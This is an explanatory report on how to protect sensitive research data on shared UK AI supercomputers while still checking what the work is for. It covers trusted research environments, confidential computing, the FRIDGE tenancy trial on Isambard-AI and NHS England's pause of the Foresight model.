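# Private computing on sensitive research data, and how to check what public AI computers are used for

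## Sensitive data, shared computers and the question of purpose

Public research computers are large machines, paid for mostly with public money and shared by scientists from many institutions. They have traditionally run simulations in long batches for fields such as physics and climate science. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer demand at Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer that forms part of the UK's national AI Research Resource. Users now want to train and run AI models there, and some want to use medical records and other data under strict legal control.

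Data is sensitive if disclosing it to the wrong people could cause harm. Patient records and human genomes are familiar examples. DARE UK (2024), a publicly funded programme that develops infrastructure for such data, also includes data on market prices, critical infrastructure and biodiversity, since a leak can also harm a firm or an endangered species. UK researchers usually analyse sensitive data inside a trusted research environment (TRE), a locked-down computing environment where only approved researchers can work and only checked results may leave. NHS England calls its own a secure data environment. In 2024, DARE UK reported that these environments had a shortage of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, and "almost no capability" to support AI research. A hospital that wanted to train a large model therefore had good reason to consider a supercomputer run by someone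 else.

Moving work on sensitive data to shared computers could lead to leaks and, less obviously, to misuse of the computers. A machine that can train a medical model on patient records can also train something its funders never meant to support, and the protections that keep the records private may prevent the operator from noticing. Purpose-of-use assurance is evidence that a workload (a computing job or set of jobs) serves the purpose for which the data or computing time was granted, and no forbidden purpose.

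### Five parties and one invented project

Suppose a group of hospitals holds the records of 200,000 patients it treated for a respiratory infection, along with the genetic sequence of the virus from each patient's swab. Its researchers want to train a model to predict how ill a patient will become from the patient's record and viral sequence. The hospitals' own servers are too small, so the group applies for time on a national supercomputer. Every project that processes sensitive data on a shared computer involves the same five parties as this one, though the names for them vary.

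| Party | In the example | Wants hidden | Wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people the data describes | The patients | Their diagnoses, from everyone outside their care | Who uses their records, and what for |
| The custodian, the body legally responsible for the dataset, which decides who may use it and for what | The hospital group | The records, from the host and its other users | Whether the team keeps to the approved project, and whether the finished model gives any patient away |
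| The researcher | The team training the model | Unpublished methods and the model, from rivals | Whether the data is good enough and the results are right |
| The host, which runs the computer | The supercomputing centre | Other users' work, from the hospital team | Whether the job endangers the machine, and whether it fits the grant of computing time |
| The public authority | The ministry that paid for the machine | Hazardous findings, from people who would exploit them | Whether a public computer is helping someone do harm |

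The ministry is in the most awkward position because it has nobody in the machine room. It can learn about the job only from the host or the hospital group, and the hospital group wants the host to see as little as possible. The custodian also employs the researchers, as is common in practice, so although it has every reason to protect its patients, it has less reason to report its own staff.

The UK's common specification for TREs, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), covers most of these parties. Its *Roles* include the data subject, the data analyst, the "information asset owner" (the custodian), the operator who manages the environment, and the output checker. There are also auditors for data handling and security, and a lay panel that represents the people whose data it is. None of the roles is for an authority concerned that someone might misuse the results.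 This omission makes sense in a specification about protecting data, but it means that no one inside the environment is naturally responsible for the ministry's question.

### The trusted research environment and the Five Safes

Most TREs in the UK, and many abroad, organise their controls under a framework called the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace it to 2003, when the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered a plan to let academics analyse confidential data under controlled conditions. The plan came with four headings: projects, people, settings and outputs. The office had added data by 2008, and a New Zealand researcher later suggested the name. Each heading stands for a question, and operators have a usual way of enforcing the answer:

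- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? Applicants must declare their purpose, funder, method of analysis and plans for the data afterwards, as HDR UK's *SAFE Project* sets out for health research, and the body that controls the data must agree before anyone gets access.
- Safe people: can the custodian trust the users? Operators verify each person's identity, require training and give everyone an individual login.
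- Safe settings: how well does the environment protect the data? Under SATRE, operators must stop users copying data out through the clipboard and must block outbound internet connections by default.
- Safe data: is there more detail than the project needs? Staff replace names with pseudonyms and load only the minimum that the analysis requires.
- Safe outputs: could the results expose anyone? Output checkers review everything before it leaves, and under University of Dundee's *The Five Safes Framework for Trusted Research Environments (TREs)* that includes what comes out of AI models.

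The word "safe" misleads people. Green and Ritchie describe the five as scales that a custodian can adjust, and they call one government body's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" meaningless. *Using the Five Safes* gives the example of a statistical office that publishes a file for anyone to download. The office can't control who uses the file or why, so all the protection must come from fully anonymising the data. In a TRE the controls on projects, people, settings and outputs are strong, so the data can stay highly detailed. That detail makes TREs attractive for training models, but it also means that protection depends heavily on the other four controls.

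Purpose is considered under safe projects, where a committee reads an application and approves it before any work begins. Output checkers, as SATRE defines them, later assess the risk that a result discloses confidential data. They have no duty to ask whether a result that discloses no confidential data could still do harm.

Some specialists who work with the framework think purpose deserves more weight than the other headings. In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava describe a long public consultation in Australia on sharing government data, in which most concerns fell under safe projects. One frequent question was how to stop people who had approval to use data for one purpose from re-using it for another. They conclude that purpose perhaps belongs above the other four headings, which deal with carrying a decision out. The Australian Computer Society went further and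 proposed new headings, including "safe outcomes", which covers the ultimate uses of a project's output. Green and Ritchie argue against this addition because it overlaps with safe projects and because adding headings makes the role of each one less clear. This seems right for planning, but it doesn't settle who checks, months later, whether the researchers kept to the purpose they stated on their application form.

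AI also makes the framework harder to apply to outputs. A person can read a table of patient counts, but a trained model is a file of millions or billions of numbers. *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques for AI (Oualha, 2025), describes attacks that test whether a given person's record was in the training data, and others that reconstruct training examples from the finished model. Large language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word. SATRE requires operators to have a written policy for files that nobody can check by hand, and that policy may simply be to refuse release. Green and Ritchie exclude AI modelling from their paper as a different kind of challenge, but they cite a review by Jefferson and colleagues which concluded that the existing five headings can accommodate it.

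### Hardware enclaves, and why the word "enclave" confuses

A hardware enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected region of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute on it. Confidential computing means running work in an enclave so that data stays protected even during processing. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines an enclave as an environment where unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use, or change the code. These parties can include the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the building. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware,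 of which software is running in the enclave. It lets someone at a distance decide whether to trust that software before sending it data.

The consortium acknowledges that the protection has limits. It says it aims to make spying by the owner economically unattractive, and it does not promise absolute security. Long invasive attacks on the chip fall outside that aim. Side channels also remain. For example, if a processor draws more power for an addition than for a doubling, someone with a power meter may be able to work out a secret number from the pattern. The technology is still moving into ordinary use for AI. On 29 May 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft for comment, *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), on protecting the data of AI workloads in the cloud.

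A TRE and a hardware enclave protect data from different people. A TRE combines a computer system with committees, training and output checkers, mainly to stop researchers and intruders from taking data out. Its operator can generally see what happens inside. A hardware enclave is a feature of a chip that prevents whoever runs the machine from seeing inside. The enclave does not check whether a project is approved, so it protects forbidden projects too. An organisation can use either one alone or put a hardware enclave inside a TRE.

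The term "secure enclave" obscures this difference because it is used for both kinds. Watson and colleagues write that a tenancy on Isambard-AI, a part of the shared computer reserved for one organisation and isolated from other users, "carves out a secure enclave". In their design, the isolation comes from separate networks and clusters of machines. SafeInsights, a hub for education research, equips its partners with "secure data enclaves" in which the partner runs other people's code. In RAND's guide, the phrase means the hardware kind. "Attestation" is also ambiguous, since RAND uses it for assurances about a model's performance or fairness, which a chip cannot certify.

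In federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends a coordinator only the resulting changes to the model, so neither the coordinator nor the other hospitals see the records. But an attacker who sees those changes can sometimes reconstruct training examples from them, as Oualha explains.

Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation to hide any one person's contribution from whoever sees the result. The noisy computation M must satisfy P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) for every set S of possible results and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Bailie and Gong (2025), in *The Five Safes as a privacy context*, treat differential privacy as one tool within the Five Safes framework. In their view, it defines privacy in a narrow technical sense and needs the framework's wider assessment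 around it.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the data stays hidden from the machine and its owner, and only the key holder can read the answer. It is slow, and by itself it does not verify that the machine performed the right calculation. The Confidential Computing Consortium contrasts it with hardware enclaves on this second point.

These techniques all control who can see the data. A project with a forbidden aim could use every one of them and still keep its patients' data private.

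### Four questions that people run together

When an official asks a supercomputing centre whether it "knows what is running", the centre may answer yes and mean any of four things.

1. Who is the user? Identity checks, individual logins and contracts supply the evidence.
2. What code runs? Someone can read the code before it runs, or rely on attestation to confirm that a particular program is the one in the enclave.
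3. What kind of job is it? Training a model, running a finished one and simulating the weather differ in power use, network traffic and running time, and inferring the kind of job from such outward signs is workload classification.
4. What is the result for? The evidence lies in the application, the funding, the team's other work and, above all, in what people later do with the output.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A fully vetted doctor can run an unapproved program, or run an approved one on data that nobody approved for it. A host may establish that a job is training a large model without knowing whether the model is about viruses or language.

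Purpose is the hard one, and the difficulty goes deeper than poor monitoring. Consider the hospital model again. A clinician will use it by entering a new patient's record together with the virus from that patient's swab, and reading off the predicted severity. Someone else could hold the patient fixed, enter thousands of altered viral sequences, and rank the alterations by how ill they make people. An insurer could use the same model to decide whom to refuse. The training run on the national supercomputer is identical in all three cases: same code, same records, same finished file. Whatever separates them happens afterwards, quite possibly on another machine. (How much such a ranking would really help an attacker is uncertain, and the argument does not depend on it.)

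Data, models and methods like these are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends, and even a complete record of a computation may not show which end it serves. Let T be such a record, including the code, the data and every intermediate value. T depends on the code, the data and the hardware, and perhaps on some randomness in training. If a benign project and a harmful one run the same code on the same data and hardware, then P(T | benign) = P(T | harmful), and by Bayes' rule, studying T does not change the odds that the project is harmful.

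That case is extreme, and different purposes often leave different traces. A script that searches hospital records for one named politician is hard to explain as epidemiology, and a training target that rewards virulence would alarm any biologist who read it. Inspecting code and data can therefore expose some misuse and confirm that a job matches the description on the application. But it cannot certify that a job with an innocent description has an innocent purpose. That requires evidence from outside the computer or continuing control over the result. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends control over the result. When developers train models on highly hazardous biological data inside a TRE, it proposes that the system bar the export of the raw model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

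### What the host loses

Whether privacy conflicts with oversight depends on whom the work is confidential from. If it is hidden only from people with no part in running it, the host that operates the computer can still see the code, files and results, and compare them with what the applicant promised. A policy of keeping patient data from the outside world is therefore compatible with close inspection by the host. Keeping the data from the host as well removes that evidence, so it is incompatible with close inspection unless something replaces what the host used to see.

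SafeInsights is an example of the milder kind that has stricter privacy than an ordinary TRE, yet someone who controls the data still reads every program. As *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes it, researchers never see individual students' records. They send analysis code to the organisation that holds the data, whose staff read the code, run it and review the totals before sending them back. The drawback for researchers is that they must show their code and wait.

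The Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS is planning the stronger kind for clinical data. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a design in which each hospital or other institution runs its own software on an isolated part of the machine and alone holds the keys to the encrypted storage. The centre supplies the equipment "without visibility into or control over" the work. An outside assessment and certification were still pending when the centre's plans appeared in April 2026. The appeal for patients is that a curious or compromised administrator at the centre should be unable to read their data. The centre would still have the institution's name, the contract, and outward signs of how much computing the job uses and for how long. From these it could tell who the user is and, to some extent, what kind of job it is.

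A compromise between the two is possible, because data can be hidden from the host without hiding the code. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists secrecy of code as an optional feature, and only some hardware enclaves offer it. A host could in principle insist on reading the program, and use attestation to confirm that nothing else runs, without seeing the patient records. The researchers might object to showing their methods, and although the host would know what code it was running, it would still not know the purpose.

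When the host can't see what a project is doing, the evidence is still available to whoever controls the isolated part of the machine, usually the custodian or a TRE operator acting for it. Under SATRE, that operator must keep basic usage figures and should record who opened which dataset and when. These records would be useful if someone investigated misuse. In the invented project, the hospital group would hold all the evidence about a model its own staff had built, and the ministry would have to ask the group for it.

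## Isambard-AI: a research enclave its host cannot see into

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK government's group of supercomputers for AI research. DSIT (2026), the science department at the time, described it as free computing for researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, and set out a plan to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030. Its largest machine is the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia processors. The other original machine, Dawn in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel graphics processors, according to the government's guidance page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Cambridge's newer machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn on the entry-level application route on 15 October 2026. The public research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) describes this route in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

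Universities are the heaviest users. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, counts 414 projects from 43 universities. Hospitals and medical researchers with confidential records also want access, and in early 2026 a team in Bristol tested a way to provide it. The team's design gives each organisation a tenancy that Watson and colleagues describe as "opaque to both the host system and any other tenancies". If this is accurate, Bristol can lend part of a national supercomputer without knowing what the borrower does with it.

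### Why an ordinary supercomputer is a poor place for patient records

Supercomputers and TREs have nearly opposite priorities. *FRIDGE*, Madge's talk on the project that produced the Bristol design, describes supercomputers as shared, public machines built for speed, with few controls on data going in or out. TREs put security first, and they have little hardware and adding more is expensive. Some rent processors from commercial cloud companies, but Watson and colleagues list compliance, cost, procurement and dependence on one supplier as drawbacks.

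The network is a less obvious obstacle. When a model is too large for one machine, the machines training it must constantly exchange data. To make this fast, Isambard-AI's network cards can move data directly between machines' memory without involving the operating system. Ordinary firewall rules work inside the operating system, so they have little effect on this traffic. Two organisations with separate accounts, files and firewalls could therefore still share an unguarded route between their jobs.

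The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, its general contract with users, do not ban personal data. They include a schedule on processing it and allow work up to the government marking OFFICIAL SENSITIVE. But users must add adequate protections themselves, because the facility does not apply them automatically. A hospital group with an ordinary account would in effect have to build its own TRE on a shared machine.

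### How a job gets in and out

FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) is a project to build that TRE once for many organisations to use. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, leads it with University College London, Cambridge and Bristol, and DARE UK funds it. The design treats part of the supercomputer as a satellite of an existing TRE, which the team calls the home TRE. The home TRE keeps its own rules, staff and approved researchers, and uses the supercomputer's processors.

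FRIDGE relies on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, stops and connects programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each program comes as a container image, which packages it with the other software it needs. Suppose the hospital group from the invented example already runs a TRE and wants to train its model on Isambard-AI. The work would go through six steps.

1. Bristol's staff take a group of machines out of the normal job queue, cut them off from the internet and from the rest of the supercomputer, and hand control to the hospital group's TRE operator. These machines form the tenancy.
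2. The operator sets up the FRIDGE software and opens a secure tunnel between the tenancy and the home TRE. From then on the two can communicate only with each other.
3. The operator loads approved container images into a store inside the tenancy. It can build its own images, starting from public ones if it wishes.
4. A researcher with permission to submit jobs sends a request from a workspace in the home TRE. The request arrives at the access cluster, the part of the tenancy that accepts outside connections. A proxy there, a program that relays messages, passes it on to the isolated cluster.
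5. The isolated cluster runs the job. It has no direct connection to the public internet. The patient records sit on encrypted storage volumes on the machines' own drives, and the system gives the job a network label so that its parts can exchange data with each other and with no other job.
6. The results return to the home TRE, where the hospital group decides whether they may leave.

The researcher never logs in to the supercomputer in the usual way, and nothing goes directly from the isolated cluster to the researcher's laptop. Output checking under the Five Safes framework therefore still happens when results leave the home TRE.

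Watson and colleagues add that the arrangement removes the need for a data-sharing agreement between the TRE and the host. This is convenient, since such agreements take lawyers on both sides, but it also gives the host a reason not to inspect users' files. The argument for doing without an agreement is that Bristol supplies machines and does not receive data, which would be hard to maintain if its staff opened files to check what a project was for.

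### Who is responsible for what

O’Reilly (2026), in *FRIDGE*, a talk by the project's leader, explains that the team adapted its division of duties from TREs in the commercial cloud. There, broadly, the cloud company secures the equipment and the customer secures what it runs on it. Madge lists the duties on each side for FRIDGE:

| TRE operator | Host of the supercomputer |
|---|---|
| Manage users | Secure the tenancy and keep it isolated |
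| Process the data | Supply a compatible version of Kubernetes |
| Bring data in and merge datasets | Give jobs access to the graphics processors |
| Release results | Support the secure connection to the home TRE |

Madge describes the principle as delegating information governance to the TRE operator. This makes sense for patient confidentiality, because the hospital group knows what its patients were told and which committee approved the study. Bristol's engineers would be poorly placed to question either.

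The division works less well for misuse, because neither column includes a duty to ask what harm a job or its results could do. An operator might still ask when approving a program or releasing a model, but in the invented project the operator works for the same hospital group as the researchers. If the operator doesn't ask, the host has no duty to notice. Madge lists "multi-party governance is difficult" among the lessons from the project.

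Complying with SATRE, the national specification for TREs, would not close this gap, because SATRE has no role for an authority worried about misuse. Watson and colleagues describe FRIDGE as SATRE-compliant and SATRE as quickly becoming the industry standard, but the follow-on project still has to assess how well the governance matches the specification. The team that will do this, from the Turing, Cambridge, Bristol and University College London, also worked together on SATRE, so an outside assessment would be more credible.

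### The 2026 trial

The Bristol trial was an evaluation carried out with Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the machine's manufacturer. Its main technical task was to close the unguarded route through the network. Isambard-AI's network cards can attach a numeric label to the traffic they send, and its switches pass that traffic only to a recipient with the same label. This is secure only if a program can't use someone else's label. The usual check relies on user and group identities, which someone inside a container may be able to change. The team instead adopted a method by Friese and colleagues that ties each label to the container's "network namespace", an identity that the machine assigns from outside the container and the container cannot alter.

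Watson and colleagues then ran four checks with small test programs:

- Two containers on the same machine with the same label could communicate.
- Two containers on different machines with the same label could communicate.
- When the team changed the label on one side, communication stopped.
- A third container tried to listen in, using the label and service number of one of its victims. It failed to connect because it had the wrong namespace.

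The last of these is the most informative, because the attack failed even though the attacker had been given the secrets. But it was a single preliminary attempt by the people who built the system. None of the four checks tested whether Bristol's own administrators could look inside, so the trial supports the word "opaque" only as it applies to other users.

Isolation had little effect on speed. A small message between two machines took about 3.11 microseconds (millionths of a second) under Kubernetes and about 2.22 without it. The labels did not cause the delay, because Kubernetes was just as slow with them switched off. Peak bandwidth still reached the network's maximum of 200 gigabits per second. At that rate a one-megabyte message takes 40 microseconds to send, so the extra 0.89 microseconds adds about 2 per cent, and even less for larger messages. The delay would slow a simulation that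 sends huge numbers of tiny messages more than it would slow the training of a large model.

The team also used the isolated network to host a large language model for users such as the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. It ran the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 across two machines with four graphics processors each. The isolated set-up produced text about three times as fast as one that followed Bristol's standard instructions. Watson and colleagues had not tried to optimise the isolated set-up and do not credit the isolation for the gain, but performance is evidently no reason to keep serious AI work out of a tenancy.

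Security within a tenancy had a larger flaw. Kubernetes can normally block a container from accessing the machine it runs on. Jobs that use the fast network need files and devices from that machine, so in the trial they ran in an area without those restrictions. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a broad attack surface and "undermines the intent of the isolation model". A malicious job might use these privileges to take over its machine and then perhaps interfere with the labels, whose security depends on the attacker being confined to a container. The listening test did not include an attacker who had already escaped the container. The team suggests several ways to narrow the privileges but had not yet adopted any.

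A smaller fault matters more for oversight. Each job kept its network label until someone deleted the job's entry in Kubernetes, so the supply of labels gradually ran down. The team fixed this by having finished entries deleted automatically after a set time, which frees the labels but also erases a record of what ran. Watson and colleagues plan to look into an archive that would keep the jobs auditable. When the host does not look into a tenancy, the operator's records may be the only detailed evidence of how someone used the machine, so an archive seems necessary for any tenancy that handles real patient data.

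### From the trial to hospital images

FRIDGE is not yet an ordinary service. The team first built a working version on Microsoft's commercial cloud, then a development version on Dawn, where the secure connection and encrypted storage were still unfinished when Madge gave the talk. On Isambard-AI, Watson and colleagues call their result a baseline that needs hardening. Storage grows only when the operator adds machines, and one component, originally written for farm sensors, is probably no longer maintained. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* lists TREs among the services that the national application portal is expected to offer as it grows.

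The next stage uses real patients' data. DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE* describes a 12-month project with £487,300 of funding that will connect TREs at the Turing and King's College London to the supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. It will test them with studies in cardiac imaging, breast cancer pathology and brain imaging. O'Reilly names three sources of data:

- UK Biobank, which has followed the health of 500,000 people for many years.
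- PharosAI, which combines pathology images, scans, genetic data and clinical histories, with linked samples from 100,000 patients.
- The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, with 170,000 brain scans from 40,000 patients and the radiologists' reports on them.

The published plan names Dawn as the Cambridge machine. If the project moves to Zenith, the team will have to get FRIDGE working on another maker's chips, though they designed it to be portable.

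These are conventional medical studies, and an official worried about weapons would probably not examine them first. But O'Reilly wants the system to serve hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers, and to extend to other sensitive datasets. The unsolved problems in the talk include how to enforce each data provider's access rules and how to fit tenancies into the government's process for allocating computing time. Who examines the purpose of each study will depend on how the allocation problem is solved. If the government allocates time to each study, an official reads each description, but if it allocates a block of time to a TRE operator, the operator may be the only one who reads them.

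### What the host can still do

Even for ordinary projects, the initial review can be brief. On UKRI's entry-level route, applicants can get up to 10,000 processor-hours, roughly what five graphics processors would provide running day and night for three months. One member of the delivery team gives each application a "light touch review", checking whether the project uses AI in a novel way, whether its outputs are clear and useful, and whether it supports government policy. UKRI also expects applicants to follow its principles on due diligence for collaborations, but its assessment criteria do not include possible misuse of the results. The hospital project would do well on all three criteria, and so would a project proposed with worse intentions but described in the same way.

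After the award, Bristol's powers come from its access terms. These cover what the university calls "Material", a broad category that includes a user's software, data and results. The terms were written for users whose files sit on the ordinary system, and their main text does not mention TRE tenancies. If the same powers applied to a FRIDGE tenancy, they would fare differently:

| Power under the ordinary terms | In an opaque tenancy |
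|---|---|
| Restrict use to the project the applicant described | Still binding, but the host cannot compare the work with the description |
| Rely on the user's answers in a due-diligence assessment | Unaffected, because the assessment needs no view of the work |
| Restrict where data comes from and goes to | Easier to enforce from outside, because the tenancy communicates only with its home TRE |
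| Ask for information about Material to verify compliance | The host can ask, but cannot check the operator's answer against the files |
| Suspend access, or halt programs and data transfers | Still possible, because the host controls the machines and the network |
| Share details of the project or Material with UKRI, or with authorities that require them | The host can pass on the application and its own usage records, and needs the operator for the rest |

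The power to halt work is the strongest of these. Bristol could withdraw the machines or cut the tunnel without reading any files. However, because the operator manages individual jobs, Bristol might have to stop a whole group of machines to end one job. It is harder to know when to use this power. The terms let Bristol suspend a user who seems to be breaking them, and halt a program when that is necessary to protect the system, other users or the university's legitimate interests. But if Bristol cannot see the work inside a tenancy, it has to rely on other grounds for suspicion, such as a complaint, a tip from the operator's staff, or an odd pattern in the usage records.

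Bristol could use its right to ask for information to request the list of approved container images, the names of the people who may submit jobs, and a summary of what left the tenancy, all without seeing a patient record. If the operator also supplied a digital fingerprint of each image, an investigator could later check that nobody had changed the list. However, an image that contains a standard machine-learning toolkit can run almost any training program, so Bristol would learn little about the purpose of a job from the list. The operator could also leave something out.

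Bristol's ordinary terms require users to make all results freely available for the benefit of society, which would fit a TRE badly. The hospital group could publish its findings, but the trained model might reveal patients in its training data, and the ministry might not want anyone to publish a model that links viral sequences to severity.

Tenancies have a separate contract, which O'Reilly calls a "shared hosting agreement" between the host and the TRE. O'Reilly says that under it the host cannot legally look inside. DARE UK lists publishing FRIDGE's legal agreements and policies among the project's goals. The important clauses for checking purpose would be those on exceptions: whether the host may look if it has good evidence of serious misuse, who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and whether the operator must report a project that has strayed from its description. The agreement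 could keep patients' records private and still require the operator to answer questions about how the tenancy is used.

Official scrutiny of the AIRR has so far concentrated on its benefits. In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of the AIRR's first phase by the consultancy London Economics. According to the contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluators were to judge whether the programme had improved access to computing and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption of AI and "safer AI". Salmon reports that they considered the early stages a success and the speed of the set-up "remarkable", and that about two-fifths of users credited the machines with new innovations, products or services. Salmon's news report does not mention sensitive data or misuse. The evaluation itself may, although it covers the set-up and first phase of operation,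 when tenancies for patient data were at most in development. The best-known findings about the AIRR therefore give no indication of how often anyone has used the powers in the table.

### From a promise to a lock

At present, a contract keeps the host from looking inside a tenancy. O'Reilly says Bristol or Cambridge could "still technically" do so if they chose to break the agreement. In the trial, for example, Bristol's team built the system image from which the tenancy's machines start, including the modified network drivers, and whoever controls that software is in a strong position to watch what runs on it. Encrypted volumes protect records on a drive, but a processor has to work on decrypted data, and an administrator with enough privileges may be able to read that data from memory.

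The Swiss centre CSCS plans environments for clinical data that would divide host from tenant much as the FRIDGE team wants to. Its plan goes further by making the host's lack of access a design principle, while FRIDGE currently relies on the host to keep its word. Only the Swiss institutions would hold the keys to their storage, but those keys alone would not hide data while a processor is using it.

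O'Reilly's proposed successor to FRIDGE, called TRUSTEE, would add confidential computing. The processors inside the tenancy would hide their contents, so that even a host that broke the agreement "cannot see the data or what is being done with it". O'Reilly reasonably argues that FRIDGE's reliance on shared responsibility may not be enough for highly sensitive data. A contract does not protect a patient's data from an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password. TRUSTEE would also let a TRE use AI workstations that belong to individual laboratories, where there is no hosting agreement, though with fewer layers of protection than on a supercomputer.

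Moving from FRIDGE to TRUSTEE would remove a last resort for oversight. Under FRIDGE, Bristol's engineers could probably find out what a tenancy was doing if a court or a minister with the right legal powers needed to know and the operator refused to cooperate. Under TRUSTEE, they could only switch the tenancy off. The operator could prevent this loss by agreeing to share the hardware's attestation of the running program with the host. O'Reilly's work plan covers testing current processors, trying them in TREs and supercomputers, and publishing code and guidance for setting them up, but it does not yet include a report to the host.

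## Foresight: an NHS model halted over what its data was for

In June 2025 NHS England, which runs the health service in England, paused an AI project inside its own secure data environment. The model, called Foresight, had been trained on the de-identified records of about 57 million people. NHS England held the data, ran the environment and checked whatever left it, whereas Bristol cannot see into a FRIDGE tenancy. The project stopped because family doctors (GPs) objected that some of the records had come from their practices for COVID-19 research, and that nobody had told them the records were being used to train an AI model. They did not allege a break-in or a leak.

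### A model that predicts the next medical event

Foresight processes medical codes much as a chatbot processes words. *Foresight*, a 2025 talk by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson of University College London (UCL) and King's College London, describes turning each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, the units a language model works with. Some tokens represent fixed characteristics, some represent the date and the patient's age, and the rest are coded events such as a diagnosis or an operation. The model learns to predict each event from the earlier ones. If a patient's events are e₁, e₂ and so on, training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁) across all patients.

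To make a forecast, researchers enter a patient's history and have the model generate many possible continuations. If 12 out of 100 include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 12 per cent. The training formula treats all events alike, so researchers can use the same model to try to predict COVID-19 complications, heart attacks or hip fractures without choosing among them before training.

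The training run was small. The model has 243 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and eight Nvidia graphics processors trained it in four days. That is 768 processor-hours. An entry-level award on the UK's public AI supercomputers would cover about 13 such runs, ignoring differences between chips. A computing provider watching for unusually large jobs would have had no reason to notice this one. The providers were Amazon Web Services and the data company Databricks, and neither could access the data, the model or its outputs, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

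### A purpose fixed in 2020

GPs in England are legally responsible for their patients' records. Early in the pandemic, so many organisations requested these records that practices struggled to cope. On 15 April 2020 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body, agreed through their joint IT committee to support a single national collection. NHS England (2026) explains in a notice to patients that it collects coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and other details from practices every month, under a direction from the health secretary that covers COVID-19 purposes.

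Those purposes are broad. They include understanding the disease and its risks, studying how the pandemic affected people's access to care, and "research and planning in relation to COVID-19".

The purpose also affects whose records researchers may use. Patients can keep their GP records out of the collection by registering an objection with their practice. A separate national opt-out generally does not apply when organisations use data to deal with COVID-19. If Foresight was not really COVID-19 research, NHS England would lose one of its grounds for not applying the national opt-out.

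Doctors were supposed to have a say in how the GP data was used. In its current notice, NHS England commits to consulting the BMA and the RCGP on every request for the data. Requests for individual-level records also go to its Advisory Group for Data and to the Profession Advisory Group, which includes both the BMA and the RCGP. The wording may have been different when Foresight began, but in mid-2025 NHS England's website described a similar review by the Profession Advisory Group.

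### One agreement, many projects

Foresight did not have its own data agreement with NHS England. In 2020, a consortium led by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the national health data science institute HDR UK, obtained access for research on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. Other projects could then join under the same agreement.

*Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by medConfidential, a medical confidentiality campaign group, describes the procedure for joining. Researchers sent a proposal to the centre's own Approvals and Oversight Board, which approved or rejected it within a month on average. NHS England's public register of data uses listed the overall agreement but, the group says, did not describe Foresight.

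The project's public catalogue entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, describes a "single model for all diseases in all individuals" that could help in future pandemics, and also screen people for disease or simulate clinical trials. It lists 29 datasets, including the pandemic GP data and records of mental health care, maternity and deaths. Ellershaw and colleagues count only eight datasets used to train the model, so the team may have used much less than it had permission to use.

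| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 June 2020 and 28 July 2021 | The Profession Advisory Group discusses the consortium's agreement |
| 22 December 2023 | Latest recorded approval for Foresight |
| 22 February 2024 | The Advisory Group for Data considers the agreement; according to medConfidential, its minutes do not mention the model |
| 7 May 2025 | The partners announce Foresight |
| 29 May 2025 | The GPs' joint IT committee asks NHS England to pause it |

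These dates help to explain how two seemingly conflicting statements can both be true. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports NHS England's statement that the Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the agreement. The BMA said it had not known about Foresight. The group's last recorded discussion of the agreement came more than two years before the project's approval. medConfidential searched the published minutes of both advisory groups and found no sign that either had considered the model before the announcement.

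This is an example of purpose drift, in which a project moves away from what its approvers had in mind, often through steps that each look reasonable. A study of heart disease and COVID-19 grew into more than a hundred projects, by medConfidential's count. One of them was a model for all diseases, and the original agreement still formally covered it.

Members of the public had helped to approve and shape the project, NHS England was promoting it, and two cabinet ministers had supplied quotes for the announcement. But the bodies representing the doctors who had supplied the GP data said they had not known about it.

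### The objection and the pause

The partners presented Foresight in May 2025 as a way to predict illness early and shift the health service towards prevention. medConfidential later complained that they had barely mentioned the COVID-19 restriction until the dispute began. However, Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported on 8 May that the model was limited to COVID-19 research.

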